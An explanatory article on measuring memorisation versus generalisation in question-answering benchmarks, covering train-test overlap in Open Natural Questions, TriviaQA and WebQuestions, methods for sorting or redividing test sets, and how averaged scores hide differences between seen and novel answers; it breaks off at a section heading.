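# Separating memorisation from generalisation in tests of language models: seen questions, seen answers and novel answers

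## Three ways to answer a test question correctly

Researchers commonly test language models on question answering. A question-answering dataset is a list of questions, each with one or more accepted answers. Researchers train a model on one part of the dataset, test it on another, and count the correct answers. They usually take the score as a sign of how well the model answers questions of that kind in general. This is justified only if the test questions differ enough from the training questions, and researchers knew little about whether they did in several widely used datasets of the late 2010s.

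Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three question-answering datasets. They sorted the test questions by their overlap with the training data and distinguished three ways a system can answer a test question correctly. It can recall the answer to a question that appeared in the training data with slightly different wording. It can answer a new question with an answer that appeared in the training data for a different question. Or it can produce an answer that no training question had.

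### The datasets and how their makers divided them

All three datasets test open-domain question answering, in which questions can be about anything and come without accompanying text. In reading comprehension, the model also receives a passage that contains the answer. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) points out that the open-domain task lets the system's builder choose the source of evidence. The answer may come from an encyclopedia, from facts stored in the model, or from a remembered training question, and a correct answer receives the same score in each case.

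The questions in Open Natural Questions come from real Google searches. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues took queries of at least eight words that several users had typed within a short period, and showed each one to an annotator with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The annotator marked the answer if the page had one. Lee and colleagues made the open version by keeping only the questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarding the Wikipedia pages. Google withholds the original test questions, so the open version uses the public development questions as its test.

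Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. For such answers the scoring also accepts Wikipedia's alternative names, so the lists of accepted answers are long. Lewis and colleagues counted an average of 13.7 accepted forms per question, compared with 1.2 in Open Natural Questions and 2.4 in WebQuestions. Answers also recur, with only 40,478 distinct answers to the 95,956 questions in the main release.

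WebQuestions is much smaller. Its makers started with the question "Where was Barack Obama born?", removed part of it, used Google's suggestion service to complete the rest, and repeated the process with the resulting questions. Paid online workers then answered a sample of the questions using Freebase, a public database of facts. Because each new question was built from a fragment of an earlier one, many share most of their wording.

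| Dataset | Training | Development | Test | Example question and answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Natural Questions | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 | What does the zip in zip code stand for? (Zone Improvement Plan) |
| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 8,837 | 11,313 | What did L. Frank Baum […] call his home in Hollywood? (Ozcot) |
| WebQuestions | 3,417 | 361 | 2,032 | What airport is closer to downtown Houston? (William P. Hobby Airport) |

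The people who typed the questions in Open Natural Questions and WebQuestions wanted to know the answers, whereas quiz writers already know them and, as Lee and colleagues observe, tend to put hints into their questions. The full version of the Baum question, for example, includes the fact that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, which someone who only wanted the name of the house would be unlikely to include.

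For each dataset, the makers randomly divided the question-answer pairs into a training set, a small development set for choosing settings, and a test set. A random split makes the test resemble the training data in subject and style, which is normally desirable. None of the three datasets contains the same question twice, letter for letter, but they can contain rewordings. If two people ask Google the same thing in different words, one version may end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

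A dataset can also be divided by source article. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built a reading-comprehension dataset from 536 Wikipedia articles and assigned each whole article to the training, development or test set, so questions about the same paragraph are always in the same set. A dataset of standalone question-answer pairs has no such unit to keep together.

### Closed-book and open-book systems

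The models discussed here learn in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model processes a large body of text called the pretraining corpus. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates this with Google's model T5. T5 receives the sentence "President Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882" with words missing, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at filling the gaps. In the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers continue the training on a set of question-answer pairs, the fine-tuning set, so that the model learns to respond to a question with a short answer.

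Suppose the fine-tuned model then answers "1882" when tested on the year of Roosevelt's birth. It may have learned the year from the sentence in the pretraining corpus or from an equivalent question in the fine-tuning data, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

Roberts and colleagues compare two kinds of system to two kinds of exam. A closed-book system has only its parameters to answer from, like a student who has to memorise the material beforehand. An open-book system first retrieves documents, usually passages of Wikipedia, and answers with their help. Five systems, all from 2019 and 2020, recur in the early results:

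- BART is a pretrained model that takes in text and generates text. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned its large version on question-answer pairs and used it closed-book.
- T5-11B is the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, also closed-book. The variant in the founding study had extra pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out.
- DPR, the open-book system of Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, retrieves the passages whose numbers best match the question's, and copies a stretch of text from one of them as the answer.
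- RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, joins retrieval of this kind to BART and trains the two together, so that it generates an answer where DPR copies one.
- Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), by Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, retrieves 100 passages, processes each one separately alongside the question, and generates a single answer from all of them at once.

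Retrieving passages does not rule out memorisation, because the open-book systems also learn from the dataset's training questions. DPR can only return text from a retrieved passage, but RAG and FiD generate their answers word by word, so they could repeat a training answer that appears in none of the retrieved passages.

### Exact match

The early studies score these systems by exact match, a measure that Izacard and Grave trace to the SQuAD paper. The scoring program converts the system's answer and every accepted answer to lower case and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. The system's answer counts as correct if it then matches one of the accepted answers exactly. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

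Having a program check answers against a list takes little effort and leaves no room for argument about individual cases, but it rejects a fair number of good answers. "April 15th" fails if the list has only "April 15". Roberts and colleagues went through 150 answers by T5 on Natural Questions that the program had marked wrong. In 20 cases the answer was right but worded differently. In another 20 the list of accepted answers was incomplete. For example, the list for a question about where the US launches space shuttles from had only "florida". A further 17 questions had no definite answer without knowledge of the date or the article behind them. The remaining 93 answers (62%) were real errors.

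People's correct answers to the same question vary just as much. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 annotators mark the answer to a question about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, and got 11 different answers, all correct.

Roberts and colleagues expect strict exact-match scoring to penalise open-book systems less, since these systems tend to take their wording from documents, as the annotators did. The scoring probably also affects the three ways of answering unequally. If an answer was in a system's training data, it appeared there in a form the scoring accepts. But a system that has to produce a new answer can get the fact right and still miss the expected wording. Some of any gap between remembered and new answers may therefore come from the scoring, though exact match alone can't show how much.

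### The three abilities

To define the three ways, we compare a test question *q* and its set of accepted answers *A* with every training question *q′* and its accepted answers *A′*.

- *q* is a **seen question** if some *q′* is a paraphrase of it and has the same answer.
- *q* has a **seen answer** if it is not a seen question, but *A* and some *A′* have at least one answer in common after the clean-up that exact match uses.
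- *q* has a **novel answer** if *A* has nothing in common with any *A′*.

The test set of Open Natural Questions includes "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and the training set includes "who played pink in the movie the wall". The answer to both is Bob Geldof. A system can answer the test question correctly by storing the training pair and matching the two wordings, without any other information about the film. Lewis and colleagues call this ability question memorization.

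Suppose another test question asks who organised the Live Aid concerts with Midge Ure, and no training question asks this. The answer is again Bob Geldof, but recalling the question about the film does not help, because the system has to connect the name with a different fact. Since the name is on the list of training answers, a system that could only choose from that list might still get it right. Lewis and colleagues call this answer classification, because classification in machine learning means choosing among fixed options. Their definition excludes seen questions, which nearly always have answers on the list too, because they are much easier and would make a system look better at choosing than it is.

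The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus is an answer in the test set of Open Natural Questions but not in the training set. A system that only chose among training answers would always get this question wrong. To answer correctly, a system has to get the name from somewhere else, such as a retrieved passage or its pretraining text. Lewis and colleagues call answering such questions QA generalization. The term is rather generous, since copying a name from the right Wikipedia passage is enough to pass.

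Lewis and colleagues present all three as abilities that a question-answering system should have, in increasing order of difficulty. People often ask search engines the same question in different words, so a system that recognises the repetition and gives the stored answer is useful. Many questions have a country, a year or a famous person as their answer, so choosing well among familiar answers is useful too. But when a single score combines the three, a prospective user cannot tell from a result of, say, 40% whether the system can answer questions that were not in its training data, and two systems with that score may differ completely in this ability.

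### Novel relative to which training data?

Whether a question or an answer is "seen" or "novel" depends on the reference set, which is the body of training data against which a researcher judges it. Lewis and colleagues used the training part of each dataset. They count Ebbinghaus as a novel answer because none of the 79,168 training questions in Open Natural Questions has that answer. The systems may still have processed his name, since Wikipedia has an article about him and T5-11B had extra pretraining on sentences from Wikipedia.

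Even in the founding study, the reference set differs slightly from the data the systems were trained on. T5-11B had also been fine-tuned on the development questions, which gave it about 10% more pairs than the other systems. Lewis and colleagues left those questions out of their comparison and warn that they may have missed a little overlap (the same question or answer in both training and test data) for this model. T5's pretraining also included some reading-comprehension datasets. Roberts and colleagues state that none of these overlapped with the three datasets here, but their statement does not cover the web text that made up the rest of the corpus.

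When a system learns a task mainly from a few thousand or tens of thousands of question-answer pairs, the fine-tuning set is a natural reference set, and a researcher can search it. A pretraining corpus is far larger and may contain the test questions themselves. Joshi and colleagues took TriviaQA's questions from public websites, so a corpus collected from the web could include the same quiz pages. A test question from one of those pages could be novel relative to TriviaQA's training set but seen relative to the corpus.

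## How repeated questions and answers are found or held out

Researchers can score seen questions, seen answers and novel answers separately by sorting an existing test set into these groups, as Lewis and colleagues did. They can also split the data again so that a chosen kind of repetition cannot occur. Sorting leaves the test unchanged, but people have to read many questions. A new split requires less reading, but every system has to be retrained on the new training set.

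### Sorting an existing test set

Answers are short, so a program can compare them. Questions are harder. Lewis and colleagues expected rules and paraphrase classifiers to miss some rewordings and to report others that were not there, so they used a program to narrow the search and let people decide. For a single test question, the procedure is:

1. Normalise all test and training answers with the clean-up that exact match uses.
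2. Compare the question's accepted answers with all the training answers, and record an answer match if any two are identical.
3. List the training questions with a similar answer. An answer is similar if it is identical to an accepted answer of the test question, or if one of the two contains the other, as "Rembrandt van Rijn" contains "Rembrandt". If more than 50 training questions qualify, keep the 50 that share the most words with the test question.
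4. If the list is empty, record that the question has no paraphrase in the training set. Otherwise, have an annotator read the list and mark any paraphrase that has the same answer.
5. If the annotator marked a paraphrase, the item is a seen question. If there is only an answer match, it has a seen answer. If there is neither, it has a novel answer.

Lewis and colleagues ran the answer comparison on every test question. For the annotation, they randomly drew 1,000 questions from each test set, and three expert annotators read the lists.

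Here is the procedure applied to five invented test questions:

| Test question (answer) | Closest training question (answer) | Identical answer? | Paraphrase marked? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the author of *Emma*? (Jane Austen) | Who wrote the novel *Emma*? (Jane Austen) | Yes | Yes | Seen question |
| Which capital city has the Larco Museum? (Lima) | What is the capital of Peru? (Lima) | Yes | No | Seen answer |
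| Who discovered penicillin? (Alexander Fleming) | None with a similar answer | No | No list to read | Novel answer |
| Who painted *The Night Watch*? (Rembrandt) | Which artist painted *The Night Watch*? (Rembrandt van Rijn) | No | Yes | Seen question |
| London is the capital of which country? (UK) | What country has London as its capital? (United Kingdom) | No | No list to read | Novel answer |

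The Rembrandt question shows why the third step uses a looser comparison than the second. The two answers differ as strings, but one contains the other, so the annotator sees the training question. The looser comparison still fails on the London question. "UK" and "United Kingdom" have no word in common, so the list is empty, no annotator compares the two questions, and the repeated question is classed as having a novel answer.

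The first two columns of figures below show the overlap Lewis and colleagues found in the real test sets. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction and are approximate, because the answer comparison covered the whole test sets and the annotation covered only the samples.

| Dataset | Answer occurs in training | Seen question | Seen answer, new question | Novel answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
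| Open Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% | about 31% | about 36% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% | about 38% | about 28% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% | about 30% | about 42% |

Only 28% to 42% of the questions in these tests have answers that do not appear in the training set. A seen question in Open Natural Questions has an average of 2.8 paraphrases in the training set, so a system had several chances to learn its answer.

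To check the annotation, Lewis and colleagues had two people judge the same 100 examples, and the two agreed on 93%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, because most questions have no paraphrase and two people marking at random would often both say no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The kappa here was 0.85, which implies that random marking would have produced agreement on about 53% of the examples. The annotators saw 1,000 questions from each test, so sampling also adds an uncertainty of at most about three percentage points to each question-overlap figure.

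### Where the sorting goes wrong

The program compares strings, and the same string can stand for different things. In a sample of matching answers from Open Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues list "8" alongside names such as Phil Simms. With a training question about the number of legs on a spider, the answer to a test question about the number of planets in the solar system would count as seen, even though the training question does not help answer it. The label is therefore less informative for a small number than for a person's name, which a system may have connected with other facts about that person.

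A long list of accepted answers also raises the chance of a match. Lewis and colleagues expected TriviaQA to have the highest answer overlap because it accepts 13.7 forms per question on average. Some of these matches are accidental. If one question accepts "Queen" for the rock band and another accepts "The Queen" for the monarch, removing the article makes them identical. But many of the extra matches must be genuine. A question that accepts both "UK" and "United Kingdom" will match a training question that has either form. Open Natural Questions has much shorter lists, so the same repetition can be missed there. The gap of eight points between the two datasets therefore probably overstates how much more often answers recur in TriviaQA.

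The search can miss a paraphrase if its answer has no words in common with the test answer, as in the London example. It can also miss one if more than 50 training questions share the answer, because a paraphrase worded differently from the test question can then be left off the list. Lewis and colleagues designed the search to miss as little as possible and describe the result as a tight lower bound on the true overlap.

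The annotators sometimes erred in the other direction. In WebQuestions, they counted the test question "where was bin laden found and killed?" as a repeat of a training question about the country in which he was killed. Both have the answer Abbottabad, a city in Pakistan, which is correct only for the test question. The questions have different meanings, but the annotators' decision is reasonable for measuring memorisation, because a system that stored the training pair would still score a point on the test.

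Some recent studies use a program to compare questions. *SciResearcher* (2026), for example, finds the nearest training question with a score that combines shared words and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). This takes far less work than annotation, but someone has to choose the score above which two questions count as the same.

### Why random division produces overlap

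When questions and answers recur in a dataset, dividing it at random puts some of them in both the training and test sets. The overlap in all three datasets arose this way and was unintentional.

Open Natural Questions has 91,535 questions, of which 79,168 are in the training set. If a test question has exactly one paraphrase in the rest of the dataset, a random split has an 86% chance (79,168 / 91,534) of putting that paraphrase in the training set. With three paraphrases, the chance that at least one is there is above 99%. The larger the training set is relative to the test set, the more likely a repeated test question is to have a paraphrase in the training set.

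Answers, unlike questions, recur because a few countries, years and famous people are the answers to many questions, while most names are the answer to only one or two. An answer that is correct for one question in 10,000 should occur about eight times among 79,168 training questions, and the chance that it is missing is less than one in a thousand. An answer that is correct for one question in a million has a 92% chance of being missing. Nearly all novel answers in a random split are therefore rare ones.

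A formula from the 1950s estimates how many there will be. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) traces it to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, after whom statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate. For a random split, it is:

share of test questions with a novel answer ≈ (training answers that occur exactly once) ÷ (all training answers, counting repeats)

To see why, suppose we take one question out of the training set and treat it as a test question. Its answer is novel only if no remaining training question has the same answer, so it must have occurred exactly once in the full training set. If we do this with every training question in turn, the share with a novel answer is the number of answers that occur once divided by the number of training questions. Real test questions were split at random from the same source, so their chance of having a novel answer should be almost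 the same.

As an illustration, imagine a training set of 1,000 questions with one answer each:

- 10 very common answers occur 30 times each and account for 300 questions.
- 100 fairly common answers occur 4 times each and account for 400 questions.
- 300 rare answers occur once each and account for 300 questions.

The estimated share of questions with a novel answer is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%. In a test set of 200 questions from the same source, about 60 would have a novel answer and 140 would have an answer from the training set. A test can therefore have mostly familiar answers even when most of the different answers in the dataset occur only once, as 300 of the 410 (73%) do here.

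The formula can also estimate how many training answers occur only once. If 36.4% of the test questions in Open Natural Questions have novel answers, then roughly 29,000 of its 79,168 training questions should have an answer that no other training question has. In WebQuestions, 57.9% of test answers also occur in the training set, even though that set is less than a twentieth of the size and should therefore leave many more answers unseen. Its answers must be heavily concentrated on a small number of things, which fits the way its makers generated each question from part of another.

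*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a proof that the estimate is very close to the true value on average. It can be unreliable in small samples because it depends entirely on how many answers occur once. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answered one question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once, so the estimated probability of a new meaning was 3 ÷ 15, or 0.20, close to the 0.21 they had set as the true value. One more meaning that occurred once would have raised the estimate to 0.27. Chance differences like this hardly matter with tens of thousands of training questions, but they would matter if someone applied the formula to a few dozen questions on a single topic.

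Overlap can also occur when training and test questions come from separate collections. *FlexiSLM* (2026), which describes a model that takes in and produces speech, compares the model's training prompts with several tests. Of the 300 questions in Llama Questions, 60 occurred word for word in the training data. So did 15 of 1,000 questions from Web Questions, and the loosest comparison by shared words raised that number to 69. Most of the exact matches were short factual questions. Different people can write the same question of this kind independently, so a match does not prove that the test set itself got into the training data.

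### Dividing by query instead of by question

Designing a split between training and test data requires deciding what must not appear in both, and the choice makes a large difference. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) reports overlap counts for a dataset in which each item consists of two sentences and a condition under which to compare them. In that dataset, 27% of the test sentences and 41% of the test conditions also occur in the training set, but only 0.04% of the complete items do, so a check for repeated items alone would miss almost all of the overlap.

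Irrelevant text can also hide repetition. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports a check for this in bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories with questions. For one bAbI task, 80.2% of the test set's combinations of a question and the sentences needed to answer it also occurred in the training set.

An early and thorough example of a split by design comes from text-to-SQL, where a system receives a question in English and has to write the matching query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. Researchers usually divided the question-query pairs at random. Many questions can have the same query, however, so most test queries also occurred in training with a differently worded question or a different name. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) calls this random division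 a question split and proposes a query split alongside it.

A query split replaces each specific name in a query with a placeholder, so that the queries for "what states border Texas" and "what states border Massachusetts" become identical. It then groups the questions that share a query and assigns each group at random to the training, development or test set. A system trained on "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?" might then be tested on which of Professor Smith's courses meet on Fridays, a question whose parts all appeared in training but never in that combination.

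They also built a deliberately limited system. It chooses a query template from the training set and fills in the names, so it can never produce a new kind of query. This is the counterpart in text-to-SQL of a system that can only choose among training answers. The table compares it with a neural network that can copy words from the question:

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template system: question split → query split | Copying network: question split → query split |
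| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising | 21.7 | 80% → 0% | 70% → 0% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95% → 0% | 100% → 4% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46% → 0% | 51% → 32% |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52% → 0% | 59% → 5% |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57% → 0% | 71% → 20% |
| IMDB | 1.5 | 0% → 0% | 26% → 9% |
| Yelp | 1.2 | 1% → 0% | 12% → 4% |
| Academic | 1.1 | 0% → 0% | 81% → 74% |

On the question split of the Advising dataset, which contains students' questions about courses, the template system beat the network by ten points, so a good score there did not show that a system could compose a query. On the query split, the network got 5 of 705 queries right, and in 675 cases its output matched another query in the dataset except for the names.

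The last three datasets contain little repetition, so even a random split keeps most test queries out of the training set, and the template system fails on both the random and query splits. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues kept only one question per query in four of the datasets, accuracy on the query split, which tests new queries, stayed the same or fell. They suspect the network did well on Academic because that dataset's questions are simple and regular. All of them begin with "return me", followed by the information wanted and sometimes a few conditions.

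A query split only works if equivalent queries look alike. Two people can write different SQL for the same request, and a program that compares strings would treat the two versions as separate queries and might put them on opposite sides of the split. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues therefore rewrote all the SQL in a uniform style, then grouped equivalent queries by hand. In ATIS alone, they found 141 such groups, containing 380 queries.

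### Keeping each fact on one side

In split-and-rephrase, a system rewrites a long sentence as several short ones with the same content. The dataset for this task has more than a million examples, but they combine only 5,544 distinct long sentences and 9,552 distinct short ones. Aharoni and Goldberg (2018), in *Split and Rephrase*, trained ordinary neural networks on it that scored up to 77.5 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences an output shares with reference texts. The best earlier system with the same input scored 48.9.

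Aharoni and Goldberg then read the outputs and found many sentences stating true facts that were not in the input. Of 1,693 sentences that a network wrote, 1,645 (97%) occurred word for word in the training set. When given only the name "Alan Shepard", repeated three times, the network wrote that Shepard was a test pilot and that he is dead. It had learned to recognise a name and list the facts that went with it in training. This worked on the test set because about 90% of its distinct short sentences were also in the training set.

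The dataset's makers had linked each sentence to the facts it expresses, each written as a subject, a relation and an object (such as a person, "born in" and a city). Aharoni and Goldberg used these links to divide the data again, so that each complete fact occurred in only one of the three sets but every type of relation occurred in training. A system could therefore learn how English expresses a birthplace without learning the birthplaces in the test.

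On the new division, the ordinary networks' BLEU scores fell from about 76–77 to 5–7, and the score of the best network with a copying mechanism fell from 87 to 25. Aharoni and Goldberg also checked the copying network's output for 20 long sentences by hand. They found that 46 of the 51 short sentences it produced were correct with the old division, compared with 11 of 54 with the new one.

BLEU distorts these results, since returning the long sentence unchanged scores about 56 on either division. The new test is also harder because the training set contains only 62% of the words in the test set, compared with 96% in the old division. A network without a copying mechanism can only write words from its vocabulary, so it cannot write many of the names in the new test. Part of the fall to single figures comes from this limit, which has little to do with whether a network can split a sentence.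 The copying network does not have this limit, so its fall from 87 to 25 is better evidence that the earlier scores depended on memorised facts.

### Removing or choosing training items

Researchers can keep a dataset's existing test set and delete whatever overlaps with it from the training set, without redividing the whole dataset. Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020) did this in *Facts as Experts*, shortly before Lewis and colleagues published their study. They used FreebaseQA, which consists largely of trivia questions and draws partly on TriviaQA, and WebQuestionsSP, a version of WebQuestions. In FreebaseQA, 75.0% of the test answers also occurred as training answers. In WebQuestionsSP, 57.5% did, almost the same share as Lewis and colleagues found for WebQuestions.

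Verga and colleagues removed every training question that shared an answer with the development or test set. This left 9,144 of 20,358 training questions in FreebaseQA and 1,348 of 2,798 in WebQuestionsSP. They tested a language model with a built-in memory for people, places and other entities. They also tested their own extension of it, which can look up facts from a database. The first model's accuracy fell from 53.4% to 45.8% on FreebaseQA and from 46.3% to 30.9% on WebQuestionsSP. The extended model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.5% on FreebaseQA and from 56.1% to 40.7% on WebQuestionsSP.

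These drops do not measure memorisation alone, because the models also had less than half of the original training questions. Deleting the same number of questions at random and retraining would show how much of each drop comes from having less data.

Verga and colleagues also tried a second filter, which removed Wikipedia passages from the pretraining text if they mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. On FreebaseQA, this filter alone reduced the first model's accuracy from 53.4% to 45.2%, about as much as deleting the training questions had. Both filters together reduced it to 28.6%, a loss of 25 points, although the separate losses add up to only 16. The model could apparently use one source to make up for the loss of the other. Removing overlap from the fine-tuning set alone can therefore leave much memorised material in place, and finding it requires searching the pretraining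 corpus too.

When a dataset is very large, researchers can select the training items that least resemble the test. *GOOAQ* (2021) presents three million questions from Google's search suggestions, with the answers that Google displayed above its search results. It cites the findings of Lewis and colleagues as the reason for avoiding a random split. The researchers first drew the test and development questions at random. They then scored each remaining item by the largest number of words it shared with any single test or development item, counting both question and answer. They filled the training sets with the lowest-scoring items, using 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 items, and also 2 million for questions whose answer is a passage of text.

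The method needs no annotators, but it weakens as the training set grows. Of the roughly 2.7 million questions with passages as answers, a training set of 2,000 contains only those least similar to the test set, while a training set of 2 million contains about three quarters of the total, including many that share more words with the test. The same problem affects the short-answer questions, where 200,000 of the 275,000 are used for training. *GOOAQ* reports that short-answer questions benefit steadily from more training data, but some of that benefit may come from training items that are closer to the test.

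Shared words are also a poor guide to paraphrase. One example is ELI5, a dataset of questions from the web forum Reddit with paragraph-long answers. Its makers had tried to remove overlapping questions using TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, had people compare the questions and found that at least 81% of those in the validation set (another name for the development set) still had a paraphrase in the training set. That is more than double the overlap in any of the three datasets that Lewis and colleagues examined, where nobody had tried to remove it.

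Krishna and colleagues built an open-book system that led the public ranking for ELI5. When they replaced the passages it retrieved with random passages from Wikipedia, the automatic score for its answers hardly changed (24.4 and 24.2), and human judges had no clear preference. They attribute this partly to the overlap between training and test questions, since a system trained on a question has little need for a passage to answer it.

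### Sorting and redividing compared

Sorting takes up people's time. Lewis and colleagues had 3,000 test questions with up to 50 candidates for each, so their annotators might have had to look at as many as 150,000 training questions, although many lists were shorter or empty. But the annotation only has to be done once. Lewis and colleagues could ask other researchers for the answers their published systems had already given and rescore them by subset. Redividing the data requires little or no reading if there is a convenient unit, such as a query or a fact, but researchers have to retrain every system, and the new scores are not comparable with published ones.

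Both methods reduce the amount of usable data. In a sample of 1,000, each of the three subsets has roughly 300 to 400 questions, so a system's score on one subset is uncertain by about five points either way. A three-point difference between two systems on novel answers could easily be chance. When the data is redivided for a single purpose, the whole test set can contribute to one score, but the redivision may shrink the data. The test set for split-and-rephrase went from 81,308 examples to 13,429, and Verga and colleagues lost more than half of their training questions.

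A sorted test set keeps the questions that people asked, in the proportions in which they asked them. If users repeat questions, the seen ones belong in an estimate of how well a system will serve them. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues make a similar point in defence of the question split, which they consider the right test when a dataset covers everything that users might want to know. But sorting cannot make the subsets alike in other ways. Lewis and colleagues note that countries, whole numbers and public figures should be less common among novel answers. A lower score on that subset may therefore be partly due to its questions being about more obscure things. A designed split can avoid this problem, because the same query or fact could have been assigned to either side.

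A designed split can also be too artificial, as with the missing vocabulary in split-and-rephrase. But even a hard split may be no harder than real use. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compares several ways of dividing data across a range of language tasks and finds that random splits consistently overestimate how well systems do on new data. Deliberately biased splits come closer but often overestimate performance too. The paper recommends collecting new and more varied test data where possible, and otherwise using an adversarial split, which deliberately makes the test set unlike the training set.

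A test set can combine the two methods by including known amounts of familiar and unfamiliar material. In *TrustSQL*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) did this for text-to-SQL by withholding some query structures from training and leaving others in with differently worded questions. They again used the ATIS and Advising datasets, but first had to merge many equivalent queries left after the earlier clean-up. On Advising questions of medium difficulty, a fine-tuned T5 model with three billion parameters got 92% right when the training set contained the query structure and 31% when it did not.

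They also tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that they did not fine-tune on these datasets. In one set-up, a program searched the training set for eight similar questions and put them into the prompt with their queries. GPT-3.5 then got 92% of the same medium-difficulty questions right for seen structures and 54% for unseen ones. In another, it worked through the task in stages and scored 63% for seen structures and 61% for unseen ones. The model was the same both times, so the large gap in the first set-up probably came from the examples in the prompt. When a model receives training items this way, the reference set has to include everything the prompt can supply.

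## How an average hides three different scores

Once researchers have sorted a test set into seen questions, seen answers and novel answers, they can write a system's total score as a weighted sum:

total = (share of seen questions × score on seen questions) + (share of seen answers × score on seen answers) + (share of novel answers × score on novel answers)

In Open Natural Questions, the shares are about 0.325, 0.311 and 0.364, the last two by subtraction. With the exact-match scores that Lewis and colleagues report for BART, the small closed-book system, the sum is:

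(0.325 × 67.6) + (0.311 × 10.2) + (0.364 × 0.8) ≈ 22.0 + 3.2 + 0.3, or about 25 points

For FiD, which generates its answers from 100 retrieved passages, it is:

(0.325 × 71.3) + (0.311 × 48.3) + (0.364 × 34.5) ≈ 23.2 + 15.0 + 12.6, or about 51 points

The published totals are 26.5 and 51.4. The reconstruction is approximate because the totals cover all 3,610 test questions, whereas the annotators looked for seen questions in a sample of 1,000. For all seven systems in the table below, the reconstructed total is 0.6 to 2.5 points below the published one, probably because the sampled questions were a little harder than the rest. The last column gives the share of each reconstructed total that comes from seen questions.

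| System | Total | Seen question | Seen answer | Novel answer | Share of points from seen questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiD (open-book) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 46% |
| RAG (open-book) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 54% |
| DPR (open-book) | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 | 56% |
| T5-11B (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 71% |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 86% |
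| Nearest neighbour, dense | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 91% |
| Nearest neighbour, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 94% |

BART gets 86% of its points from a third of the questions. A system that answered 26% of the questions correctly in every subset would have almost the same total but would be far more useful to someone with new questions. FiD depends much less on repetition. But as Lewis and colleagues point out, its total suggests that it can answer half of the questions people type into a search engine, and it answers only about a third of those whose answers are missing from the training set.

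The ranking of two systems can also change from one subset to another. T5-11B beats FiD on seen questions, 77.2 to 71.3, but loses on novel answers, 9.4 to 34.5. In the weighted sum, FiD loses 1.9 points to T5-11B on seen questions but gains 8.1 on seen answers and 9.1 on novel answers, for an overall lead of about 15. If seen questions made up more than about 81% of the test and the other two subsets kept their relative sizes, T5-11B would have the higher total. Lewis and colleagues suggest that T5-11B's size and its better grasp of how questions are worded help it store and recognise training questions.

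Two systems with similar totals can differ in opposite directions on different types of question. In *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Mao, He and colleagues (2020) use a language model to write a possible answer, a supporting sentence and a page title for each question, and add these to the search query. When they combined the search results with DPR's and used BART to generate the answers, the system scored 45.3 overall, 0.8 points higher than RAG. It scored 2.8 points lower than RAG on seen questions, but 3.2 higher on seen answers and 2.2 higher on novel answers. They conclude that their system depends less on memorised questions, although differences of two or three points on a few hundred questions are weak evidence for that.

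The other two datasets show the same steep decline from seen questions to novel answers, but the systems compare differently. On TriviaQA, FiD scores 87.5, 66.9 and 42.8 on the three subsets, and BART scores 67.3, 16.3 and 0.8. DPR scores slightly higher overall than RAG (57.9 to 56.8), even though RAG is better on seen questions (82.7 to 80.4). On WebQuestions, the closed-book T5-11B scores 82.1, 44.5 and 22.0, nearly the same as the open-book RAG's 81.0, 45.8 and 21.1. T5-11B presumably learned some of these novel answers in pretraining. *UnitedQA* (2021) also reports the decline for two stronger open-book systems on Open Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

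### Copying the answer of the nearest training question

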